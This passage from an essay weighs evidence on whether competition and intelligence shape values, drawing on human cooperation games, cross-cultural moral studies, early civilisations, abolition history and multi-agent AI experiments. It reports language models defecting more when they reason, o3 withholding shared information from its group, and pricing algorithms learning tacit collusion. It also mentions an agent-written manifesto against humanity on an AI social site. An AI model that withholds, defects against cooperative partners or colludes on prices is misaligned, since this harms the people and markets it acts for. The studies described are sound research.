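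Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) studied the effect of intelligence among humans in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. They gave students an abstract reasoning test, divided them into higher- and lower-scoring groups, and had the members of each group play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with one another. Each round had a 75% chance of being followed by another.

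Groups that scored higher and lower on intelligence began with similar rates of cooperation. Cooperation then rose to nearly 100% in the higher-scoring groups and fell in the lower-scoring ones. The gap came from small but persistent differences in how players responded when a partner had just cooperated. Intelligence made much less difference in games without a conflict between immediate gain and later loss.

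An earlier version of the study also reported how long the players took to decide. After the first few rounds, higher scorers cooperated quickly and took longer to defect, as if cooperation had become their rule. But they did not follow it blindly, since the two kinds of group cooperated equally often when another round was less likely.

Within the human range, more intelligence can help people find and keep a profitable bargain. Self-interest would lead to the same choices as caring about a partner, so the experiment does not show that intelligent people care more about their partners.

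### When calculation replaces a rule

Whether calculation would replace moral rules, as Millidge suggested, depends on how well an agent can judge exceptions. An agent keeps a rule as long as it would gain less from well-judged exceptions than it would lose by looking for exceptions and misjudging some of them.

Suppose an agent often has the chance to steal. In one case out of 20, it would get away with the theft and gain 10 points. In the rest, people would find out and it would lose 50 points. The agent can follow the rule "never steal", which earns 0 points, or judge each case.

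| Share of chances that are safe | How often the agent judges correctly | Average gain from safe thefts | Average loss from mistakes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 90% | 0.45 | 4.75 | −4.30 |
| 1 in 20 | 99% | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 1 in 20 | 99.9% | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 1 in 200 | 99.9% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

An agent that is right 90% of the time does much better with the rule, because chances to steal safely are rare and most of the thefts it thinks are safe are not. Even an agent that is right 99% of the time should keep the rule if it loses 0.1 points for each case it judges. Only the agent in the third row should drop it.

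In the last row, everyone else also becomes better at catching thieves, so safe chances to steal become rarer and the rule is worth keeping again. Any upper limit therefore depends on how an agent's intelligence compares with that of the agents around it. This gives some support to Goetz's expectation that more capable agents would have ethics of their own, as long as they deal with equals.

*Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025) presents an evolutionary model in which reasoning carries a penalty. Cooperation can persist when the penalty is small, but in strong dilemmas a moderate penalty leads to a "valley of defection". So reducing the penalty does not steadily erode cooperation in this model.

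The commenter who objected that people readily drop habits such as asking for lifts also gave the example of someone who has walked the same way for decades but changes their gait as soon as they put on high heels.

The condition above answers part of this objection. People learn within a step or two that their usual walk doesn't work in heels, and the mistake is seldom serious. But a thief may not learn for years that a theft was unsafe, and may then lose a lot. So even a selfish person has reason to be slower to make exceptions to "never steal" than to change their walk.

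But this cannot fully explain human honesty. Cohn and colleagues (2019) handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at reception desks in 40 countries. About 40% of the employees who received a wallet without money contacted its owner, compared with 51% of those whose wallet contained some. A selfish agent looking for profitable exceptions to honesty should have been less likely to contact the owner when the wallet contained money. The employees may have cared about the owner for the owner's own sake, or wanted not to feel like thieves.

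### Language models that reason at length

Researchers can vary the amount of calculation more directly in language models, the programs behind chatbots. Some, called reasoning models, write out many steps before they answer. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, tested whether writing out these steps makes models less cooperative. In their public goods game, each of four players starts with 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a common pot, which the experimenters double and divide equally among all four. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with 200 points, but a player gets back only 50 points from its own contribution of 100.

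OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials, while its reasoning model o1 contributed in 20. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in all 100, and its "thinking" version in 2. The models in each pair may differ in more than reasoning, so comparisons within a single model are more informative. Li and Shirado made two such comparisons. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) and *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) each provide another.

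| Model | Game | Cooperation without written reasoning | With it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Public goods, one round | 96% | 33% (15 steps) | Li and Shirado |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Public goods, one round | 99% | 93% | Li and Shirado |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation games | 28.5% | 26.5% | Affonso |
| Llama 3.3 70B | The game where reasoning lowered its cooperation most | 100% | 6.9% | Liu and colleagues |

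Reasoning lowered cooperation in every row, but the drop ranged from two to 93 percentage points. We should expect the drops in the one-round game from an agent that works out its own interest, because contributing loses it 50 points whatever the others do.

Repeated games are a better test of Millidge's idea. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game, in which they could join a group whose members could reward and punish one another. Ordinary models contributed on average between 13.7 and 18.7 of 20 tokens a round, while reasoning models contributed between 5.4 and 12.6. People in a similar experiment had contributed 18.3. But OpenAI's o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning setting rose, from 9.3 tokens at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, though the last figure comes from a single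 run.

Calculating agents can also hurt themselves. Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 in the same groups for ten rounds of a game, and o1 earned more than its partners by contributing less. But groups of only GPT-4o earned over five times as many points as groups of only o1. The models did not know in advance that the game would be repeated.

In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the players did know that each round had a 99% chance of leading to another. They played up to 500 rounds and could see up to 80 previous rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, Gemma 3 12B cooperated 2.7% of the time when it could see no previous rounds, but always cooperated when it could see the previous round. Stevens and Hauser described the same need for memory.

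Showing the models a longer record of past rounds reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. Written reasoning often made the drop larger, apparently because it focused on old defections. In a game of trust, Gemma's cooperation fell from 51% with two visible rounds to 9.5% with 80, and its average reward fell from 8.6 to 5.2. So the models cooperated less because they reasoned badly about a long relationship, not because they were intelligent enough to do better without cooperating.

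Liu and colleagues then trained another model, Mistral 7B, on examples of reasoning about future benefits in the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, the model's cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game, and also rose in three games it had not been trained on. Nearly all the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate rather than to think ahead.

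More recent reasoning models respond strongly to how their partners behave. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 in 20-round prisoner's dilemmas against scripted partners. The three models cooperated in 91% of rounds with generous partners and 18% with exploitative ones. Their overall cooperation rates were between 52% and 57%, compared with 43% to 57% for older models without long reasoning.

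The newer models also understood the game better. In a version where cooperating always served the player best, they cooperated every time, while the older ones did so only about 60% of the time. De Melo and colleagues caution that the two generations differ in training and size as well as in reasoning.

The newer models behaved differently from one another in the last round, when partners could no longer retaliate. Claude always cooperated with generous partners, while GPT-5.2 always defected against them. Gemini always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. All three could work out that defecting would earn more points, so calculating ability does not explain why only some of them defected.

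Models can fail to cooperate even when they have nothing to gain by refusing. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, told groups of ten agents to maximise their group's total revenue and let them share information at no cost. OpenAI's o3 achieved only 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. When the system automatically answered every request for information, o3 reached 95%, so it had failed mainly by withholding information. Across eight models, general ability did not predict the group's success.

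Affonso's comparison of 25 models points to training instead. The models had similar scores for strategic reasoning, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Which company made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability. OpenAI's newer small models cooperated less than its older ones (1.5%, down from 50%), while Google's cooperated more (57%, up from 8%). These models can be similarly intelligent and still differ widely in their tendency to cooperate, which is evidence against the idea that intelligence above some minimum determines an agent's values.

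## Evidence from human societies that developed apart

People everywhere have nearly the same brains, but their societies differ greatly in surroundings and history. Comparing societies therefore comes close to varying the environment while holding hardware and intelligence fixed. If the environment determines values, societies that never met should share values where they face similar problems and differ predictably where their problems differ. If accidents matter more, societies in similar conditions should often differ in ways those conditions can't explain.

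### Seven rules in 60 societies

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, used game theory to predict seven moral rules that should exist everywhere: help your family, help your group, return favours and injuries, be brave, respect your superiors, divide disputed resources fairly, and respect other people's property. Respect for superiors, for example, corresponds to yielding to a stronger rival in the hawk-dove game, which saves both sides a fight.

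They tested the prediction on 60 societies from six regions of the world, using 3,460 paragraphs about ethics from a large archive of anthropologists' reports. They recorded whether each paragraph presented any of the seven kinds of behaviour as good or bad. They found 962 such judgements, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Pacific islands of Chuuk, where people admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone.

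The typical society had evidence for four or five of the seven rules, and each rule appeared about equally often in all six regions. Societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to have evidence for more of the rules, so some of the gaps probably come from missing reports.

The figure of 961 out of 962 is less impressive than it looks, because the coders could count a phrase such as "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. People seldom use the word "loyalty" for something they condemn. The rules are also general enough to hide serious disagreements. In an experiment that Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe in a comment on the study, one player did three times as much work as another. The player who did more work thought it fairer to split the earnings three to one, while the other preferred an equal split as fairer.

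The seven rules overlap with Goetz's list. Helping your group includes loyalty and forming alliances, bravery and respect relate to status, and property rules concern resources. But none of the rules is about independence, and the philosopher David Wong asked in another comment whether the theory could accommodate autonomy. Moral rules also show what people want from others, which may differ from what they want for themselves, since a society needs a rule against theft only if some of its members would like to steal.

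Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the study to 256 societies in *Moral universals*. They listed words for each rule, such as "alliance" for group loyalty and "birthright" for property, and used a computer to count them in 9,653 paragraphs. The table shows the share of societies with evidence of each rule.

| Rule | 60 societies, human readers | The same 60, word counts | All 256, word counts |
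|---|---|---|---|
| Help your family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Help your group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Return favours and injuries | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Be brave (or generous, in the word counts) | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Respect superiors | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Divide resources fairly | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Respect property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

The word counts mostly overestimate how often a value is mentioned. For family values, the count was 579 paragraphs, while human readers had found only 138. The method also doesn't separate praise from blame, since "helping your family is good" and "helping your family is bad" get the same score. So although the larger study is good evidence that people in most societies talk about these matters, it is poor evidence that they agree about them.

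Alfano and colleagues found only small differences between regions and between ways of getting food, though such a rough measure could miss larger ones. They also read some of the paragraphs themselves and found apparent exceptions. One anthropologist reported that the !Kung of southern Africa do not value fighting and admire healers instead. Another wrote that Pashtun families in Pakistan encourage children to steal, as a sign of self-reliance.

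Societies that share all seven rules may still rank them differently. Curry and colleagues could not measure this, but they had the impression that some societies put family before group and others did the reverse, and that the duty to take revenge sometimes but not always outweighed the wish for harmony.

### Seven early civilisations

Societies that developed separately on different continents are a better test. In *Understanding Early Civilizations* (2003), the archaeologist Bruce Trigger compared seven of them: Egypt, southern Mesopotamia, Shang China, the Aztecs and their neighbours, the Classic Maya, the Inka, and the Yoruba and Benin of West Africa. He assumed that features they shared without historical contact came either from ways of thinking common to all humans or from similar practical constraints.

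All seven had a ruling class that lived on what farmers produced. Rulers displayed their power through monumental buildings and fine art, according to the book's chapter *Cultural Constants and Variables*. Trigger told the McGill Reporter (2003) that he was struck by how similar their religions were. In each, people believed that the gods kept the world going and needed people's sacrifices to survive. Farmers fed the upper classes and the gods, and in return the upper classes kept order and limited how much they took.

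Trigger found that farming and economic behaviour were far more diverse than expected, while religious beliefs followed a single pattern. Scholars who think that practical needs shape societies usually expect economies to be most alike and religions to vary most. This finding makes it harder to derive a society's values from how it makes a living.

The civilisations differed most clearly in what upper-class men considered a good life. An ambitious Egyptian wanted to be a successful official, and books of advice told him not to overeat at his superior's table. The Aztec ideal was to be a great warrior, and the Yoruba admired successful politicians, many of whom had begun as traders. Trigger thought an Aztec nobleman and an Egyptian official would have found each other disgusting but could have exchanged ideas about managing people.

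So men in all these civilisations sought status, but they had to do very different things to get it. This fits the earlier argument that competition leads to some convention about who yields but doesn't determine which one. The evidence supports Goetz if the value is status, but not if it is glory in battle.

### One dimension of complexity

Trigger compared seven cases in depth. The Seshat project, a databank of historical and archaeological evidence, covers hundreds in less detail. *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2018) used Seshat to compare 414 societies from 30 places over the last 10,000 years. It combined 51 variables into nine characteristics, including population, territory, levels of hierarchy, writing and money.

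A single dimension accounted for about 77% of the variation in these nine characteristics, compared with about 11% if the characteristics had been unrelated. A society with a large population therefore usually also had officials, written records and coins. The researchers also left out one region at a time and tried to predict the characteristics of its societies from the rest of the world. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the typical score was 0.91 for North America but 0.08 for Southeast Asia, which had just eight societies in the test.

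This is good evidence that institutions develop in similar ways on different continents. But none of the nine characteristics is a value, and two societies with the same score could admire very different people, as the Egyptians and Aztecs did.

The later test, *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022), is more relevant to competition. It compared 17 possible causes by checking which of them predicted a society's size, hierarchy and government a century later. Productive and long-established farming predicted these, as did military technology, especially the combination of iron weapons and cavalry. Class divisions, trade, irrigation and belief in gods who punish wrongdoing got little or no consistent support.

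The researchers used military technology to estimate how much war a society faced, reasoning that people invest in expensive defences when their neighbours threaten them. If this reasoning is right, competition between societies favoured large, well-organised states with many ranks. People in such states presumably had to learn obedience, so war probably affected values too, though the study did not measure this.

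### Foragers who keep leaders down

Competition among members of a small group can have the opposite result. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* (1993), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm surveyed 48 small societies and described how their members stop anyone from taking charge. They criticise, ridicule or ignore a man who gives orders, or move away from him, and they may kill him if he is dangerous enough. Among the !Kung, a hunter who kills a large animal is expected to speak of it modestly, and the others complain about how thin it is to keep him from thinking of himself as a chief.

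Boehm thought that people generally, including foragers, like to dominate but dislike being dominated even more, so most will settle for equality. The weaker members of the group act together to keep down the strongest, an arrangement he called a reverse dominance hierarchy.

This fits Millidge's condition of roughly equal power. In a comment on the study by Curry and colleagues, the economist Herbert Gintis suggests that hunting weapons created this equality among our ancestors, because physical strength no longer kept a leader safe once any man could kill any other who was asleep.

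Boehm's account of foragers is consistent with the finding that people everywhere approve of respect for superiors. Curry and colleagues counted respect for parents and elders under that rule, and people can respect their elders without obeying a chief.

Foraging does not guarantee equality either. On the Pacific coast of North America, some peoples who lived mainly on fish had hereditary nobles and slaves. They could catch and store large amounts of salmon, so a family that controlled a good fishing site had something valuable to defend. Inequality may depend more on whether people can store and inherit wealth than on whether they farm. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* similarly reports that in most societies inequality grew as people relied more on food production and had larger surpluses to pass on.

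### Energy and attitudes to hierarchy

The historian Ian Morris turned such observations into a general theory in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015). He argued that the way people get energy determines which forms of society work best, and that these forms favour certain values. Foragers move around and own few things, so they have little need for kings. Farming societies need people to do hard, repetitive work and to respect property, and those that accepted hierarchy grew larger and displaced the others. Industrial economies do better with educated workers who can move freely between jobs, so people in them have come to see inherited rank as unfair.

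| Morris's summary of attitudes | Foragers | Farmers | Users of fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political hierarchy | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Differences in wealth | Bad | Good | Middling |
| Men ranking above women | Middling | Good | Bad |
| Violence | Middling | Middling to bad | Bad |

If Morris is right, competition leads to different values under different conditions, and modern people share foragers' dislike of kings without having inherited it from them. This supports the idea that environment shapes values, but it counts against treating any particular attitude to hierarchy as the natural result of competition and intelligence.

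Morris describes broad tendencies and accepts exceptions, such as classical Athens, a farming society whose male citizens governed themselves. A more serious problem is that most of what we know about farmers' values comes from people who could write, who usually belonged to or worked for the upper classes. Many farmers may have obeyed their lords without thinking that there should be lords. During the English peasants' revolt of 1381, the preacher John Ball questioned the social hierarchy by asking who had been a gentleman when Adam dug and Eve spun.

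### Fairness and markets

Experiments can test some of these ideas on living people. Joseph Henrich and colleagues (2001) had people in 15 small societies, including foragers, herders and farmers, play Ann and Bea's game, in which two players divide a sum of money that both lose if the second player refuses the offer. The players did not know whom they were playing with.

Students in industrial countries usually offer between 40% and 50%. In the 15 societies, average offers ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Machiguenga rarely refused even low offers. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some people refused offers of more than half, probably because accepting a large gift there puts the receiver under an obligation.

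Offers tended to be higher where people traded more in markets and where their work required more cooperation. The people of Lamalera, for instance, hunt whales in large crews and have detailed rules for dividing the catch. In a second round of experiments in 2010, Henrich and colleagues measured market exposure by how much of their food people bought. Offers were again more equal in communities that bought more of their food.

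These results may also explain why fair division was the rarest of the seven rules. Curry and colleagues suggested that people in the 60 societies they studied dealt mostly with relatives, neighbours and superiors, and less often with strangers of equal standing. Equal division is most useful between strangers, because they may have no later chance to make up for an unequal split.

The experiments do not prove that markets make people fair, since fair-minded communities may find it easier to trade. Members of a world religion also made higher offers in some of the games. In the first study, people who traded more than their neighbours did not consistently offer more. This suggests that people follow a standard their whole community has learned, instead of each working out fairness from personal experience.

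### Did the end of slavery depend on Christianity?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that slavery ended mostly because of the Christian belief that God made all human beings and gave them equal standing. They would like to believe that people would have reached this idea by any route, but they don't think history happened that way. If they are right, this moral progress depended on a particular religion, and conditions alone don't explain all major changes in values.

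Historians agree that religion was important in the British campaign, which began the process that ended legal slavery in most of the world. Nine of the 12 founders of the main British committee against the slave trade, formed in 1787, were Quakers. But belief in a common creator was clearly not enough to turn people against slavery. Christians had tolerated it for most of the previous 1,700 years, as David Brion Davis emphasised in *The Problem of Slavery in Western Culture* (1966), and many American ministers used the Bible to defend it.

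Economic interest does not explain the change well either. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery once its sugar colonies were in decline. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies were still profitable when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. Thomas Haskell (1985) proposed a less direct economic link that resembles Henrich's findings. He thought that people learned through long-distance trade to keep promises to strangers and to consider the distant effects of their actions, including the suffering of the enslaved people who produced the sugar they bought.

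Christopher Leslie Brown gave more weight to accident in *Moral Capital* (2006). Many people in Britain had disliked slavery for decades without doing anything about it. In Brown's account, the American Revolution changed this. Each side accused the other of hypocrisy about liberty, and opposing the slave trade became a way to show that Britain deserved its power. Without that war, the campaign against the trade might have come much later or failed.

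The history therefore supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about contingency better than their claim about Christianity. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, under a revolutionary government hostile to the Church and after a huge uprising by enslaved people in what is now Haiti. Napoleon restored slavery in 1802. The idea of equal concern for everyone is also older than Christianity. Mozi and his followers taught it in China in the fifth century BC, though they did not end slavery.

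Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that Christian universalism lasted partly because it gave Christians a reason to convert foreigners, which helped the religion spread. If so, competition between religions favoured a belief in universal worth. That makes the belief less of an accident than they imply, because followers of any religion who seek converts everywhere have a reason to teach that everyone is worth converting. But they can still hold converts as slaves, as Christians did for centuries.

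Enslaved people in every period have run away and rebelled, so the wish for one's own freedom does not depend on particular historical events. Millions of people who were not enslaved also came to demand freedom for others, but that does seem to have depended on such events.

### Why counting societies can mislead

After Britain gave up the slave trade, it used its navy and its diplomats to make other countries do the same, so the dozens of countries that eventually banned slavery are not independent cases. Francis Galton raised this objection to comparisons between societies in 1888, and anthropologists still call it Galton's problem.

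Suppose two rules work equally well, and 12 societies all follow the same one. If each society settled on its rule independently, the chance that all 12 would agree is 1 in 2,048. If they inherited their rules from three earlier societies, the chance is 1 in 4. Copying between neighbours also makes chance agreement more likely, as it does among firms.

Curry and colleagues used a sample designed to reduce this problem, but they acknowledge that the sample does not eliminate it. Their 60 societies include the Serbs and the Amhara of Ethiopia, who are mostly Christian, and the Hausa, Somali and Wolof, who are mostly Muslim, so some of the rules these societies share may come from shared scriptures. Morris's third stage is even harder to test, because industry began in one part of the world and spread together with European ideas. Farming is a better case because it arose independently in about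 a dozen regions.

Studies can also depend on one another. The review *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* found eight quantitative studies of how social complexity evolves, six of which used the Seshat database. If Seshat contains a systematic mistake, all six may repeat it.

One such mistake led to the retraction of a 2019 *Nature* paper, in which Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues used Seshat to argue that belief in gods who punish immoral behaviour appeared only after societies had become large. The analysis treated missing evidence about many early societies as evidence that they lacked the belief. Small early societies often had no writing, so a belief could seem to begin when people first wrote it down. Bret Beheim and colleagues showed that the conclusion depended on how the analysis handled the missing evidence, and Whitehouse's team retracted the paper in 2021.

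A later analysis by members of the same team, *Explaining the rise of moralizing religions* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022), found that war and available resources encouraged both large societies and moralising religions, and that neither of the two directly caused the other. *Gods are watching and so what?* points out a problem with the definition used in some older data, which counted a god as moralising only if it had also created the world. That would leave out any lesser spirit that punished thieves.

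### The limits of a shared brain

Even completely independent societies could not show that values don't depend on what an agent is made of, because all of these societies consist of human beings. If people in 60 separate societies praise loyalty, this may be because every society needs it or because human brains incline people towards it. Trigger allowed for both kinds of explanation, and comparing human societies cannot distinguish between them.

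The differences between societies are more informative. The !Kung mock a boastful hunter, while the Egyptians taught their sons to please a superior. Both have the same kind of brain, so having a human brain does not determine how people feel about rank, and conditions seem to explain a good deal of the difference.

But the effect of those conditions may depend on the brain. Boehm's explanation of equality among foragers assumes that people resent being dominated. Creatures without that resentment might accept a chief even if they lived in the same bands and carried the same weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that another species would have reacted differently to each historical event, which would have changed the events that followed, so its values could have moved further and further from ours.

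## Evidence from artificial agents

Computer programs can compete without a human brain and, unlike corporations, without people making their decisions. They are therefore the only available agents whose hardware plainly differs from ours. Researchers can also run the same competition hundreds of times from the same starting point, which nobody can do with civilisations.

Many programs have learned from human writing, so any human-like values they show may come from that writing rather than from competition or intelligence. Programs that learn only by playing against one another avoid this problem, but they are much simpler.

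### Rankings without a wish for rank

Rachum and colleagues trained 300 populations of six programs each to play Chicken. Each program began with its own untrained neural network. Reinforcement learning then made actions that brought more reward more likely. In each round the programs met in random pairs, and each could see only its opponent's identifying number. Attacking a dove earned 5 points, yielding to a hawk lost 2, and a fight lost both players 10.

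The programs settled into pairs in which one usually attacked and the other usually yielded. Across the 300 populations they formed 248 distinct hierarchies, none of which appeared in more than three populations. So the game reliably produced a hierarchy, but which program ranked highest depended on chance.

Only 17 of the 248 hierarchies contained a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Such cycles are also rare among animals. If a coin toss had decided each of the 15 pairs among six programs, only about 2% of hierarchies (720 of the 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible ones) would have had no cycle. The rankings may have been so consistent because each program used one network against all its opponents, so learning to attack one made it more likely to attack the next.

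As in the earlier Hawk-Dove example, yielding is better than fighting back, and a settled pair gains a combined 3 points a round. But the program at the bottom loses 2 points every round. If the programs could not tell one another apart and all played hawk equally often, they would do so 38% of the time and each lose about 0.8 points a round on average. The bottom program would therefore be better off without the ranking.

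To test whether recognition mattered, the researchers replaced the opponent's number with a random one in some rounds. The more often they did this, the weaker the dominance relationships became.

The researchers also tested whether a ranking could pass to new members. They took two experienced programs from a settled population and added four untrained ones, each of which took the number of a missing member. The relationships among the four newcomers matched the original ones with a median fidelity of 80%, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The newcomers had never met the programs they replaced, so they presumably learned their places from how the two experienced programs treated them, and then behaved similarly towards one another.

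The programs were rewarded only with points, so a ranking arose without any built-in desire for rank. This is good evidence that dominance hierarchies do not depend on a brain of any kind. It is much weaker evidence that competition produces a desire for status, because the programs never had the chance to give up points for a higher rank, and each may have learned only a separate habit for each of its five opponents.

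The choice of game also made a hierarchy likely, since one player always yielding to the other is a stable outcome of Chicken. Rachum and colleagues found that the top- and bottom-ranked programs were the least likely to be part of cycles, as in 20 groups of laboratory mice. But they had chosen the programs' learning speed to make the results match the mice as closely as possible, so the resemblance is weaker evidence than it seems.

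### Programs that punish and forgive

Some learning programs also develop something like reciprocity. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), two programs set prices for rival firms in a simulated market. They started with no information about the market, could not communicate with each other, and learned only from their profits.

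Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered what both firms had charged in the previous round. It therefore faced 225 possible situations and kept a table of 3,375 estimates of long-run profit, one for each price in each situation. After each round it moved one estimate slightly toward the new evidence. With a learning rate of 15%, for example, an estimate of 10 followed by evidence of 12 would become 10.3. The program usually chose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried one at random.

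The programs learned to keep prices high. Their profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. High prices alone do not prove cooperation, because a badly trained program may not have learned that it would earn more by charging less. So the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for one round. The other cut its own price in response, and in more than 95% of cases this made the undercutting unprofitable. Both programs then gradually raised their prices again.

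None of the programs learned to punish forever. Calvano and colleagues suggest this is because the programs kept trying random prices while they learned, so an unforgiving pair would soon have been trapped in a price war. Forgiveness therefore served the same purpose as in the repeated games.

Prices stayed close to the competitive level when the programs had no memory or gave no weight to future profits. Even with both, two identical programs settled on the same constant price in only 28% of sessions. In the others, one firm charged more than the other or prices rose and fell in a cycle.

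This experiment comes close to the most informative test of Goetz's claim, because the programs competed and had learned no values from people. The result supports the claim as it applies to reciprocity. It also suggests that reciprocity requires very little intelligence if the agents get enough practice, which for these programs typically meant hundreds of thousands of rounds. But a table of expected profits contains nothing like anger at a cheat, and with only two firms in the market, neither program could choose its partner or show loyalty to one.

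### When learners end up defecting

Three papers from 2026 examine why some self-interested learners cooperate while others do not. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the conditions mathematically. Suppose again that helping loses the helper *c* points and gives the other player *b* points, and let *g* be how much a learner values a point in the next round compared with a point now. A strategy that cooperates until the partner defects, and then never again, can be stable if *g* is greater than *c*/*b*. This is the earlier rule for direct reciprocity, with *g* replacing the chance of meeting again.

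Their simulated learners more reliably reached a different strategy, which cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the previous round. It requires *g* to be greater than *c*/(*b* − *c*). If *b* is three times *c*, the threshold is one third for the first strategy and one half for the second. The second strategy requires more patience but recovers from mistakes, because two players who have both just defected go back to cooperating.

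Tit for Tat is not a stable result of this kind of learning. A patient learner whose partner plays Tit for Tat does best by always cooperating, so it has no incentive to stay ready to retaliate.

Reputation can also sustain cooperation among agents that learn. If a learner sees a stranger's reputation with probability *q*, helping only those with a good reputation is stable when *g* × *q* > *c*/*b*. Similar conditions therefore favour cooperation whether agents inherit or learn their strategies, which supports Goetz's view that the mechanism matters less than the situation.

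But a favourable situation does not guarantee that learners will learn to cooperate. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 learners, each described by its chance of cooperating after its partner cooperated and its chance of cooperating after its partner defected. Each learner kept changing these chances in the direction that most quickly raised its own payoff.

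Whether a learner gains by cooperating more depends on how much more often its partner cooperates after the learner cooperates than after it defects. Suppose *b* is 1 and *c* is 0.5. If Bea cooperates 90% of the time after Ann cooperates and 20% of the time after Ann defects, each extra act of cooperation loses Ann 0.5 but brings back 0.7 on average. If Bea's figures are 60% and 30%, each extra act brings back only 0.3 on average, so Ann does better by cooperating less.

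When all the agents learned at the same speed, the population ended up always defecting. When learning speeds varied, the population reached a generous form of Tit for Tat, which always returns cooperation and forgives about half of all defections. In both cases the agents first became unforgiving, but when speeds varied, the slow learners were still returning cooperation after the others had stopped forgiving, which made cooperation worthwhile again.

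Variety also mattered in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026), in which a team at Google trained neural networks on prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each network played half its games against another learning network and half against simple fixed strategies chosen at random. The networks had to work out what kind of partner they had from its moves, and they learned to cooperate with one another. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies, or told each network what kind of partner it faced, the networks ended up defecting against each other.

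The networks came to cooperate through attempts to exploit each other. Playing against varied partners taught them to adapt quickly, which also made them easy to exploit. A new network trained against one of these adaptable networks learned to make it cooperate while taking a larger share of the points. When two of these exploiters played each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation until both cooperated.

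Competition and the ability to learn are therefore not enough to determine whether agents become cooperative. The conditions that helped these learners, different learning speeds and many kinds of partner, are common among animals and people but may be less common among thousands of copies of one program. Copies could evolve generosity towards each other if selection acted on the whole design, but that argument does not apply when each copy separately learns to raise its own reward.

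### A social network for AI agents

The programs in these experiments could do little more than choose a price or a move in a game. Agents based on language models can negotiate, make friends in conversation and discuss what they value. But language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, and companies then train them further to behave in ways people like. If such an agent praises loyalty, the simplest explanation is that it learned to do so from human writing.

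Moltbook, a discussion site only for AI agents, opened in late January 2026, and the agents on it seemed to be forming a society. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) analysed the site's first nine days, during which 27,269 agents wrote more than 137,000 posts and 345,000 comments. Within three to five days, the agents were discussing government and trade and had founded a religion based on lobsters, with five tenets and a god called Lorb.

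The researchers counted these subjects by searching for keywords, so the figures show what agents wrote about rather than what they did. The agents' interactions looked much less like a society. Of about 148,000 pairs in which one agent had replied to another, only 4.1% had replies in both directions. Almost 89% of comments answered the original post rather than another comment, and nearly half of the site's communities became inactive within an hour of being created.

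The agents were also busiest during North American and European business hours. Software can run at any hour, so this pattern probably comes from the people operating the agents. Zhang and colleagues called the result an "illusion of sociality".

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate agents acting on their own from agents directed by people. The software behind most of the agents wakes them at regular intervals of four hours or more, so irregular posting suggests that a person stepped in. Li measured irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a score of about 0.2, while three posts within half an hour followed by a long gap might give 1.7.

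Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which suggests they ran by themselves, and 54.8% scored above 1, which suggests human involvement. The rest were unclear. Li also traced six widely noticed phenomena, including the religion and a manifesto against humanity, and found that none began with a clearly independent agent.

The method can misjudge individual agents, because technical faults also make posting irregular. A 44-hour shutdown gave the method some support, since operators had to reconnect their agents by hand and the agents with irregular timing returned first. But this may show only that their operators were paying attention, not that they decided what the agents wrote.

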